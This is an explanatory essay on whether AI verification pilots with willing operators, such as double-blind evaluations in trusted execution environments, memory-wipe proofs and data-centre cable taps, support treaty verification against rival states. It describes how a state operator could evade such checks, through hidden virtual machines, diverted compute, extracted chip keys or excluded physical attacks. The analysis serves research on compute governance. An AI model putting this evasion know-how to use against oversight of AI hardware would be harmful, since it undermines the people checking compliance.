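# Do AI verification demonstrations run by willing operators count as evidence for treaty verification between rival states?

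## Remote attestation, treaty verification and two kinds of operator

AI verification means checking claims about how someone uses AI hardware without relying only on that party's word. Companies use it to reassure customers and business partners. AI policy researchers have proposed a more ambitious use, which is to help states check each other's compliance with any future agreement to limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Much of the technology is the same for both uses. Many data-centre chips already contain it, and several small trials have used it.

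In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced one such trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several other partners. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators put confidential test questions to a Gemini model inside a protected environment on Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Google could not see the questions. The pilot worked, and all the participants had wanted it to. Suppose two rival governments have agreed on a limit for AI training, and one has to check the other's data centre. The inspected government owns the building and the chips, and it may have good reason to cheat. How much should the pilot raise confidence in that inspection?

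Here, the operator is whoever owns or runs the hardware (some papers say "prover"), and the verifier is the party that wants assurance about what the hardware is doing. In a cooperative demonstration, the operator wants the system to work and does not try to defeat it. Adversarial verification should still work when the operator tries to cheat undetected.

### How a chip reports what it is running

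The protected environment in the pilot was a trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave. A TEE is a part of a chip that isolates and encrypts a computation so that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it. Cloud companies sell access to such environments as "confidential computing". A hospital can use one to process patient records on a rented machine without showing them to the company that owns it. Besides encryption, the hospital needs evidence that the remote machine is a genuine protected one and is running the agreed program. Remote attestation, a signed report from the chip to a distant party, is meant to provide that evidence. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the DeepMind pilot, sets out the steps.

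Remote attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to the chip. The secret numbers and the certificate together form the root of trust, which every later step assumes is sound. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to issue certificates, the later steps prove nothing.

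When the machine starts, it measures its software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Each layer measures the next before handing over control. *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example in which code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core. The order matters because the layer beneath records any tampering before the tampered layer can run.

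The chip then puts the measurements into a report and signs it. The report includes a nonce, a number the distant party has just made up, so that the operator cannot send an old report from when the machine was running acceptable software. It also includes a public key the environment generated at start-up. This ties the encrypted connection to the measured software and stops another machine from passing on a genuine report while collecting the data itself.

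The distant party then verifies the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. A fingerprint is of little use unless the distant party knows which program produces it, so Trask and colleagues want as much of the software as possible to have public source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical copy. The lowest layers of the processor's own code remain closed, so the distant party has to trust the manufacturer for those.

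The distant party releases its data, or the key that unlocks its model weights, only if every measurement matches. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, stresses that the order matters, because a system that loads weights or accepts user data before the check holds sensitive material for a time on a machine that nobody outside has examined.

AI work adds a complication because most of the arithmetic happens on a graphics processor (GPU), while an ordinary processor runs the operating system and supplies the data. In the DeepMind pilot these were an NVIDIA H100 and an Intel processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how NVIDIA's part of the system works, much of which the company has not documented. The H100's protected mode works only with a processor that can run a confidential virtual machine,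 a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the owner of the physical machine cannot read it.

A checking program inside that virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, from the key that signs the GPU's reports up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It then fetches the GPU's signed report, which contains 64 measurement records, and compares these with reference values from NVIDIA. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. The GPU and the virtual machine also set up shared encryption keys, because whoever controls the host machine could otherwise read the data passing between them.

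The distant party does not have to check the chips separately. Gloria Z explains that the virtual machine can bundle the GPU's attestation with its own. The processor's report then shows that the approved checking program was running, and the program's result shows that the GPU passed.

This gives the distant party good grounds to believe that genuine chips started a particular program, provided, as Trask and colleagues state, that the company running the machine and the company that made the chip do not collude. Most commercial customers can easily make that assumption.

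### What a treaty verifier has to learn

A treaty verifier needs to know much more than which program a chip has started. For example, a treaty might ban training runs above an agreed amount of computation, a case that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through. Scher and Thiergart's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation, has proposed a treaty with a strict threshold of 10^24 operations.

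Most schemes for checking such a rule start with declarations, much like those states make to the International Atomic Energy Agency about nuclear material. The operator states what its chips did and when, and supplies hashes in place of confidential details. Gloria Z divides the verifier's task into three checks. The first is that the declarations are accurate, so an operator must not pass off a training run as ordinary chatbot use. The second is that the declared work complies with the rules, since an operator can truthfully declare a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices. The third is that the declarations are complete, with no significant computation missing.

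Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, use nearly the same division but split completeness in two, because an operator can hide work in a data centre that the verifier knows about or build one that the verifier does not. They also draw a consequence for the whole scheme. A cheat who wants to escape detection will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the smallest of the separate chances:

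P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

If a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations, 95% of declared breaches and 95% of secret data centres, but only 10% of hidden work in known ones, its chance against a sensible cheat is about 10%. (The figures are only an illustration, and the rule leaves aside small violations spread over several routes.)

Attestation can do a lot for accuracy, because the report identifies the software that an attested machine started. It can also help with compliance if the parties can write the rule into that software, for example by approving a program that answers users' questions, logs each job and cannot train a model. Completeness is much harder, because an accurate report about one virtual machine doesn't show what else is running. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware and do the forbidden work there.

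Such concealment requires diverting only a small share of an operator's computing. In Gloria Z's rough calculation, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and the operator diverts 1% of the total, or 10^17 operations a second. The diverted share reaches the 10^24 threshold after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100. Verification gets harder as the operator grows, because a state with a million such chips would need to divert only one in ten thousand of them for the same period.

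Scher and Thiergart's main remedy is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier confirms the entries, partly by re-running some of the work. The two then try to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In Gloria Z's example, the forbidden run takes about 280,000 chip-hours, a little under 4% of what the 10,000 GPUs can deliver in a month. Chips outside the register have to be found separately, by inspection or by tracking sales from the factory onwards.

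### The willing company and the rival state

A company in a pilot and a government under a treaty might own the same chips, but they differ most obviously in motive. Google wanted outsiders to believe its model's test scores, and a failed pilot would have embarrassed it. A state that has signed a limit on training may gain a great deal by secretly exceeding it while its rivals comply.

A less obvious difference is how an operator would use its physical access to the machines, which Google had too. Commercial data centres rely on locked cages and cameras to deter a rogue employee, but a state could take chips to a laboratory before any inspector arrived and work on them for months. Gu and colleagues describe the threat model for NVIDIA's system, which is the list of attackers and attacks the system should withstand. It covers an attacker who controls the host machine and even one who pulls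 the GPU out of its slot, but not one who opens the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside.

Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine a state spending billions of dollars to defeat verification. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for monitoring AI training, likewise requires a system to withstand government hacking groups that attack hardware, software and supply chains. A state's influence over suppliers may matter most. A company normally buys its chips from a manufacturer that has no reason to risk its reputation for one customer, but a government can pressure a manufacturer within its borders, so the assumption that the two do not collude looks much weaker.

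Commercial confidential computing is meant to guard against ordinary dishonest operators, who fall between these two. They include a cloud company that would cut corners to save money and an administrator who would look at customers' data if nothing prevented it. They are willing to cheat but have limited budgets and little influence over the chipmaker.

A cheating state also has something to lose, like what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that is willing to cheat but only if it expects to stay undetected. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced this category between two older ones: the semi-honest party, which follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, and the malicious party, which may do anything. Aumann and Lindell thought that the covert adversary described much behaviour in business,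 politics and diplomacy. Shavit applies the idea to treaties, where the operator may benefit from breaking the rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant.

Under their definition, a procedure has deterrence factor ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, so cheating is risky but can still succeed. In one of their protocols, one party prepares two scrambled versions of a calculation, and the other opens one at random to check that it is sound. A single bad version is therefore caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten versions, ε rises to 9/10.

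How large ε has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the verifier catches it. On a simple expected-value reckoning, cheating does not pay when εL > (1 − ε)G, that is, when

ε > G / (G + L)

If the gain from a secret training run equals the loss from exposure, a detection rate just over one half is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the rate must exceed 90%. A state that has stopped caring about exposure, perhaps because it plans to leave the treaty anyway, is no longer a covert adversary in the relevant sense, and no realistic detection rate will deter it.

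### Five claims a demonstration might support

When a demonstration succeeds, people may take it as evidence for quite different things. Five claims are worth keeping apart.

1. The parts work together. Processor, GPU, attestation service and evaluation software, often from different makers, produce a usable result.
2. Organisations can use them. The engineers, lawyers and security staff of separate institutions manage to agree on what will run and to approve it.
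3. The cost is bearable, counting slower computation and staff time as well as money.
4. The system resists an ordinary dishonest operator, one who would read the data or swap the program if that were easy.
5. The system resists a state that owns the chips, can take them apart, has influence over suppliers and wants to stay undetected.

For a treaty, the claim that verification can resist a state has to include the claim that it covers all the relevant hardware. A government that cannot break the attestation on its chips may still do the forbidden work on hardware the verifier never sees.

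The people who run and cite these pilots sometimes have different claims in mind. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote that a 2024 pilot with staff of the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute was "not about the attestation process"; they wanted to see how two organisations could jointly approve a computation. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, cites the same pilot as a sign that verification which protects secrets is already possible for AI, but later warns that it might be foolhardy to bet on today's confidential computing if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Harack's two statements are consistent if the first is about whether the parts work and organisations can use them, and the second is about whether the system would resist a state.

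## What the demonstrations did and what they left untested

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, organised the 2024 pilot with staff of Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot rehearsed the kind of exchange that Google DeepMind later carried out, in which one side keeps its model private and the other keeps its questions private. Neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, an old, small language model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the Institute's questions.

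### Two organisations and one protected machine

Each organisation set up a small cluster of servers running OpenMined's PySyft software. The cluster held the organisation's asset (the model or the questions) and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The test ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a separate machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, both in their protected modes.

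A researcher from either side could study the mock versions, write a test in Python and submit it with rules about what data could go in, who could see the output and when the code could run. Both organisations then read and signed the code. After that, the protected machine received the model and the questions over an encrypted connection, ran the code and sent the result to the researcher who had proposed the test. The machine then shut down and removed whatever was left in it.

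With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so the participants spent about 96% of the session agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues thought the shorter time was hardly worth studying because ordinary engineering could reduce it. They had set out to assess how much the participants trusted the protection, how much staff time the platform needed, and how long each organisation took to get internal approvals, but they published a figure only for the joint session. They reported informal feedback on trust. Participants found the technical detail heavy and wanted something like the lock icon that shows web users a connection is secure.

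In principle, neither organisation had to trust Microsoft, which hosted the machine, because the machine's chips signed reports on their own state. But attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked those reports, so Microsoft helped to verify the machine it was hosting. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run such a service, although the participants would then have to trust whoever did. They describe no attempt to steal the model, read the questions or pass off a false report. They also leave open whether the timing of messages between GPUs in larger clusters might leak information about a model.

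OpenMined later conceded in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had missed its central milestone, because neither organisation had used the enclave to protect anything confidential. The two Gemini pilots of 2026 reached it. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac and colleagues said the purpose was to prevent benchmark contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test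 questions beforehand.

The 2026 Gemini pilots were closer to a treaty inspection in one respect, because the evaluators put their secret prompts on hardware owned by Google, the company they wanted to keep the prompts from. In 2024, a third company owned the machine. But Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required the evaluators to trust Google more. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system inside the protected machine. Its source code is open, but each build requires private signing keys.

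Real secrets also made the code harder to inspect. In 2024 both sides could read everything, including the model's architecture. Google wanted to keep some of Gemini's code private. A method from Trask and colleagues lets a company black out parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But Gemini relied on proprietary functions that were not on any such list, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering for a pilot. Some of the code therefore ran without inspection or automatic checks. The team told AVERI, which accepted this.

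AVERI could reasonably trust code it had not inspected, since Google had little to gain from stealing prompts in a pilot meant to show that it couldn't steal them. But an inspector at a rival state's data centre would have to treat uninspected code as the most likely place for cheating.

Trask and colleagues again found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review rather than computing. More such trials are likely because the US standards agency NIST plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software.

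### Keeping control of software on someone else's machine

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a proof of concept for a less friendly relationship. Mithril builds enclave software, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI. In the scenario, a "custodian" owns a powerful model and leases it to a "borrower", who runs it on their own premises. The custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights, and wants to track how much the borrower uses the model and be able to switch it off.

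The custodian ships the borrower a server with no model on it. Its Intel processor supports SGX, an older kind of enclave that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. When the enclave starts, it sends an attestation report to the custodian's own server, which sends the encrypted weights only if the report passes. Before answering any query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has queries left. If the custodian turns that server off, the check fails and the model stops answering.

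Mithril demonstrated this with COVIDNet, a small medical model. The system blocked queries when a user had used up the query allowance and when the custodian's server was down. These tests checked whether the features worked, and Mithril published no performance measurements with them. An outside audit had covered BlindAI, the underlying software, at an earlier stage, but Mithril does not report that anyone acting as the borrower tried to copy the weights or forge a permission.

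The borrower resembles an inspected state in that it has the controlled machine in its own building. But the custodian chose and shipped the hardware, whereas a state would normally own its chips long before an inspector arrived. The switch also controls only one copy of one model, and the borrower could run anything on other machines.

Academic prototypes have since extended the approach to audits and training. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Cambridge in which an AI company and an auditor load a model and a test into an enclave. The enclave publishes the score with a signed statement tying the score to that exact model and test. Members of the public who later use the model can check that it is the one the auditor tested.

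Their prototype ran on Amazon's cloud, in enclaves that could not use a GPU. They compressed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available Meta model, to four bits each so that it would fit in the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 58.9% for an uncompressed copy on a GPU. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on the GPU.

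In their abstract, Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of using the enclave at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices in their table imply a ratio of about 48. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The 21.7 figure matches the price on an ordinary processor without an enclave, $2.61, which the enclave slightly more than doubles. The researchers expected enclaves with GPU support to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five.

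The threat model of Schnabl and colleagues includes attackers who intercept network traffic, copy the contents of memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state or exploit side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use). They argue that isolation and memory encryption keep such attackers from the data. They cite published attacks on other enclaves but describe no attacks on their own enclave.

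Everyone involved also has to trust Amazon. The usual assumption that the host and the chipmaker will not collude gives no protection here, because Amazon both designs these enclaves and runs the cloud. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose whose attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but it puts the secret model and questions in more places, any of which could leak them.

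For a treaty that limits training, the most relevant prototype is *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). Running on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, it produces signed statements about what someone did to a model, such as training a particular architecture on a particular dataset to produce it. Training data is often too large for protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter it after the enclave has measured it. The prototype therefore hashes each record, along with its position in the dataset, when it reads the record. It multiplies the hashes together, so the product doesn't depend on the order in which the training program picks the records, but it does change if the owner swaps or repeats one.

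Training GPT-2 on a large collection of books took 401 minutes without this checking and 425 with it. Lighter jobs slowed down more. Calculating simple statistics for the same collection took 332 minutes without checking and 577 with it, because checking each record took nearly as long as processing it. These comparisons leave out the time added by the protected mode, which was on in both cases.

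Chantasantitam and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the host machine, its disk and its network, and may try to forge reports or load altered software. They excluded physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory or swapping the GPU, and left side channels to other researchers. They modeled the design's messages in Tamarin, a program that searches for ways an attacker could break a protocol's stated goals, and it confirmed that the goals hold. This is stronger evidence than an informal argument, but the model assumes that the chips keep their keys secret and treats the processor and GPU as a single trusted unit. A state that extracted a signing key from a chip could produce false statements without breaking the protocol.

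### Proving that a machine has forgotten

Engineers at Amodo Design have been working on the harder problem of completeness without relying on the chips to report accurately. If an operator trains a secret model between declared jobs, the results have to stay somewhere in the machine until the operator can use them. A verifier who could make the operator erase all the memory, and confirm the erasure, would force the operator to lose that work or move it out of the machine. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the first experiments.

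The verifier has the operator fill the memory with specified data, then asks for random pieces of it. If the operator can return any piece immediately, the memory must be full of the verifier's data. Sending enough data to fill a whole rack would take two to three hours over a fast link, so the verifier sends a short seed from which the machine generates the data. But the operator could then cheat by keeping secret files in memory and recomputing pieces from the seed when the verifier asks for them.

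To prevent this, each memory location n gets a label that depends on earlier labels:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the locations on which n depends, and ‖ means joining the values together. An operator who has thrown a label away has to work through a long chain of others to get it back. The verifier allows only a short time for each answer. If q is the number of hashes a cheat can compute in that time, and γ is the smallest number needed to recover a missing label, the scheme is secure when

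q < γ

Amodo first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. The team then measured hashing speeds on a server processor, which computed 40.9 million hashes a second, and on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. They assumed that a message and its reply take one millisecond, during which a cheater with the same processor could compute 40,900 hashes, and they set γ at 65,536.

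Labels that are easy to recompute are useless, so the machine has to calculate many more than it keeps. Filling 130 gibibytes as a single block would require 9.1 trillion labels, about 2,000 times as many as would fit, and samdorey calculates that this would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel was far faster on the test machine. Scaling up from that result, samdorey estimates 43 minutes for one tray of a GB200, a newer and larger NVIDIA system that the team had not wiped.

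That estimate leaves out disks. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Again by extrapolation, a GB200 tray with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten that. When samdorey wrote, the team had not yet worked out how long the questioning would take on large systems or how to wipe the memory in network switches.

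The verifier in this scheme doesn't need a certificate from NVIDIA or Intel, so the scheme suits a distrusted state better than attestation does. But the verifier does need to know how fast the state can compute. With the figures above, γ is only 1.6 times q, so an operator that secretly attached a hashing device twice as fast as Amodo's processor could recompute missing labels in time. A shorter deadline would restore the margin, and samdorey thinks one millisecond is generous because switches in modern data centres add only microseconds. Amodo's engineers acted as both operator and verifier, and samdorey reports no trial in which someone tried to keep a file through a wipe.

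A wipe also achieves little if the operator can first send the secret results elsewhere. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable out of a data centre and recording hashes of all the traffic for later checks. They assume the operator will try to smuggle data out, for example in the timing of messages, and their design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. As of June 2026 they had not built a demonstration device, which they expected would take a small team of engineers a few months.

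### What protection costs on current chips

The 2024 pilot, the Gemini pilots and the training prototype all used the H100, which is no longer NVIDIA's newest design. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of under 5% for the overhead of the protected mode in the Gemini pilots. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives more detailed figures for the B200, a later chip. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on one machine with eight B200s, with protection on and then off.

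The slowdown in answering users' queries depended mainly on the software. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, once Asad and Grunseid had configured everything well. A single GPU running unmodified software lost 35 to 39%, and their changes reduced the loss to below 1%.

Much of the difference comes from how the processor sends commands to the GPU. With protection on, every command crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. A model may need nearly 200 commands to produce each token. In a simplified test, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it bundled them into a single command.

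Asad and Grunseid measured a larger slowdown for training. Each training step took 11 to 13% longer in most of the configurations they tried, and 24% longer with one lower-precision format. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange results, and the protected mode encrypts all of that traffic. Asad and Grunseid consider the resulting delay a limit of the hardware. A state might accept a slowdown of that size under a treaty it wanted, but the slowdown could be considerably larger in the training runs that a treaty would restrict. Those runs use many machines, whereas the test used only one, and the protected mode blocks the usual fast route between GPUs in different machines.

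Asad and Grunseid took the protection itself as given. They did not check whether it would withstand an attacker, or time the attestation.

### Attackers in the design and attackers in the test

The table compares the trials. The last column gives each team's reasons for thinking its system would withstand the attackers it considered.

| Demonstration | Who ran the hardware | Who vouched for the machine | What the team measured or showed | Attackers the design assumed | Grounds for confidence |
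|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues | Microsoft | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Time to agree on a test and run it | An untrustworthy host; partners who might look at each other's assets | Chip protections; both sides read all the code |
| Gemini pilots, Trask and colleagues | Google | Google, relying on Intel and NVIDIA chips | A completed test with real secrets on both sides | A host that does not collude with the chipmaker | Chip protections; partial code review |
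| Leased model, Mithril Security | The developers, in the borrower's role | Intel's chip, with the custodian checking | Query limit and off-switch | A borrower who wants the weights or unlimited use | Chip protections; earlier audit of the underlying software |
| Audit prototype, Schnabl and colleagues | Amazon | Amazon | Cost, speed and test scores | Network, physical and privileged attackers | Written argument |
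| Training statements, Chantasantitam and colleagues | The researchers | Intel and NVIDIA | Added running time | An attacker in control of the host, but without physical attacks or side channels | Formal check of the protocol |
| Memory wipe, samdorey | Amodo Design | Nobody; the verifier checks the answers | Small-scale wipe, hashing speed, disk speed | An operator who hides data and recomputes labels | Calculation that q < γ |
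| B200 benchmarks, Asad and Grunseid | Confidential.ai | Outside the study | Speed with protection on and off | None examined | None offered |

None of these teams reports asking anyone to defeat its system. Several of them named a hostile party in the design, but "secure against a malicious host" is an assumption about what the chips can do, not the result of a trial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it rates proposed mechanisms. It treats licensing by remote attestation as feasible in the near term if the scheme builds on existing commercial enclaves, but as needing further research if the scheme requires "governance-grade adversarial resistance".

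A threat model lists the only abilities an attacker is assumed to have, and its designers can argue, or sometimes prove, that none of them is enough to defeat the system. A real opponent can look for attacks that the list leaves out. A well-equipped state trying to defeat the training prototype would probably begin with the physical attacks that Chantasantitam and colleagues excluded.

A demonstration can also succeed without revealing a mistake. Amodo had to correct its first published wipe times because the calculation had left out part of the requirement to use only labels that are hard to recompute. An honest operator would not have noticed the error, because its machine would have filled its memory and returned the right answers with either kind of label. The omission would have mattered only if the operator was trying to keep data that should have been wiped.

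Companies do sometimes pay outsiders to look for weaknesses in systems like these. Ten people from the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google service that runs AI models on protected servers. They examined its overall architecture, its encrypted channels and the hardened platform for Google's own AI chips, but the agreed scope excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform.

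## The case for demonstrations as a first step

Few of the people who build or promote AI verification systems think they could withstand a hostile state today. Gloria Z, one of the more hopeful writers on enclaves, calls current ones unacceptably vulnerable under a treaty's threat model. Proponents mostly argue that demonstrations should come early in the work. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, describes the field as climbing a ladder towards more robust and more precise tools. On this view, a trial with a willing operator is one of the lower rungs and can be worth having even though it would not stop a hostile state. Amodo also reports that Lucid Computing, a startup, has moved on to a testbed with a government-funded red team. Both companies would gain from more spending on verification, but academics and independent researchers make much of the same case.

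### Problems that papers miss

In OpenMined's pilots, most of the effort went into getting two organisations to agree on what code to run, which researchers can simply assume in a paper. Google's proprietary functions also did not fit the method for hiding code safely. Both results would have been hard to predict from a description of how enclaves work.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such practical obstacles at a workshop run by two non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the main difficulty is producing trustworthy evidence when operations are complicated, the parties barely trust each other and much of the material is secret.

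The Future of Life Institute initiated a smaller workshop focused on treaties. About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits met for two days in Berkeley, California. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed on a minimum viable product. The operator would declare its workloads, and the verifier would check them using devices added to the data centre and a separate computing cluster that lets very little data out. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

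Cankaya reports growing interest in building small versions of verification clusters and taps on a data centre's cables, because demonstrations made from off-the-shelf components can be "close to representative" of what a treaty would need. This claim does not support the attestation pilots, because they depend on trusting the chips, which the cluster-and-tap design avoids.

Even for taps, the claim covers only components, not how an opponent would behave. A team could build a tap from a smartNIC (a network card with its own processor) or an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture). SmartNICs are easier to experiment with, but FPGAs offer better security. A team that wanted quick results would probably choose the smartNIC, so its demonstration would be least representative on security, where a state would concentrate its effort.

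The participants also identified a possible conflict with Security Level 5, a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states. The standard may require encrypted traffic inside the data centre, which would make the traffic harder to check with a tap. Trials are not the only way to find such problems, since the participants found this one through discussion before anyone had built the full system, but people in a discussion can only find the conflicts they think of.

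Problems found in friendly trials will probably recur between rival governments and be worse. The solutions used in those trials, such as AVERI accepting code it had not inspected, may not work between rivals.

### Private AI services as a source of funding

Gloria Z doubts that governments could quickly force AI companies to make their operations auditable, and proposes building on a product the companies already want to sell, AI services that keep users' messages private. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, have published designs for such services, which run in enclaves so that even the provider should be unable to read the messages. The user's app checks an attestation report before it sends anything, and the company has to let outsiders examine the software behind the report.

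A treaty auditor could go through nearly the same steps. The company would add a policy to the software, such as recording how much computation each job used and regularly writing a summary to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The auditor would check the attestation report and read the log without seeing users' conversations. Verification would then mean extra checks on infrastructure that companies had built for their own reasons.

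Some commercial work has already identified a danger that a treaty system built on attestation would also face. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and, according to Gloria Z, heavily emphasised incomplete measurements. If the software's fingerprint omits a setting that affects its behaviour, an operator can change that behaviour and still produce a perfect report.

Proof of the exact model version answering a query is another product with two uses, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Customers could confirm that they are getting the model that outside evaluators tested, and a developer could detect tampering by its own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a particular set of weights.

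Commercial buyers may not pay for protection against a state, since Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its service robust to extreme adversaries. Companies may also let the protection they have already bought weaken by neglecting updates, ignoring revoked keys or replacing a real check with one that verifies nothing. Gloria Z would look for this complacency first if attacking such a system.

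Gloria Z replies that most of the known weaknesses can be fixed and that years of red-teaming can build confidence. For chips that outsiders cannot inspect, the remedy is open hardware. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for security chips, and some of these designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Parties that distrust each other have long relied on public encryption methods and open-source operating systems, and Gloria Z expects them to rely on open security hardware too.

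The reply addresses concerns about bugs better than concerns about the root of trust, because publishing a chip's design does not reveal whether the manufacturer kept a copy of its keys or whether a government has obtained one. Gloria Z lists this among the problems without a settled solution.

Private customers care what happens to their own data but have little reason to pay for an account of what every other GPU in the building is doing. Commercial demand is therefore likely to improve the accuracy of declarations much more than their completeness.

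Export controls may create a customer for verification whose interests are broader than a chatbot user's. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways for the United States to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They focus on methods that could be in place in about a year, and suggest that these could also help monitor future AI agreements. The US government has good reason to expect some buyers to lie, so it might pay for tougher checks than a chatbot user would. But American export rules do not cover chips that China designs and makes for itself, and an exporter's demand for inspections does not mean that a rival state has agreed to them.

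### Faults that look like cheating

In some verification schemes, the verifier re-runs part of the operator's work and compares the results. The same computation can produce different outputs on different runs even when the operator is honest, so the verifier has to know how often this happens before it can treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating. Proponents of demonstrations rarely spell out this argument.

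*AViD Workshop 2026* gives two causes for a model's output varying between runs. Some models send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice of parts can vary. The other cause is rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they can add numbers in a different order on each run. A tiny difference can change which word a model picks, and everything after that word may then differ too.

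If a verifier makes n checks and honest work fails a check with probability f, the expected number of false alarms is

n × f

Suppose the verifier checks 10,000 jobs a month and 1% of honest jobs fail. It should expect about 100 alarms, and random variation will commonly move that number by ten or so in either direction. Five real violations would disappear in the noise. If better engineering cut the failure rate to 0.01%, the verifier would expect one alarm a month. Five violations would bring the total to about six, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one month in a thousand. (These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that faults occur independently.)

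Working with a willing operator is a good way to measure f, because the verifier can be fairly confident that the mismatches are innocent. A willing operator is also the right partner for reducing f. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype at the May workshop that is meant to overcome the variation between runs. Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic from a rack of NVIDIA H200s and recomputes some of the work.

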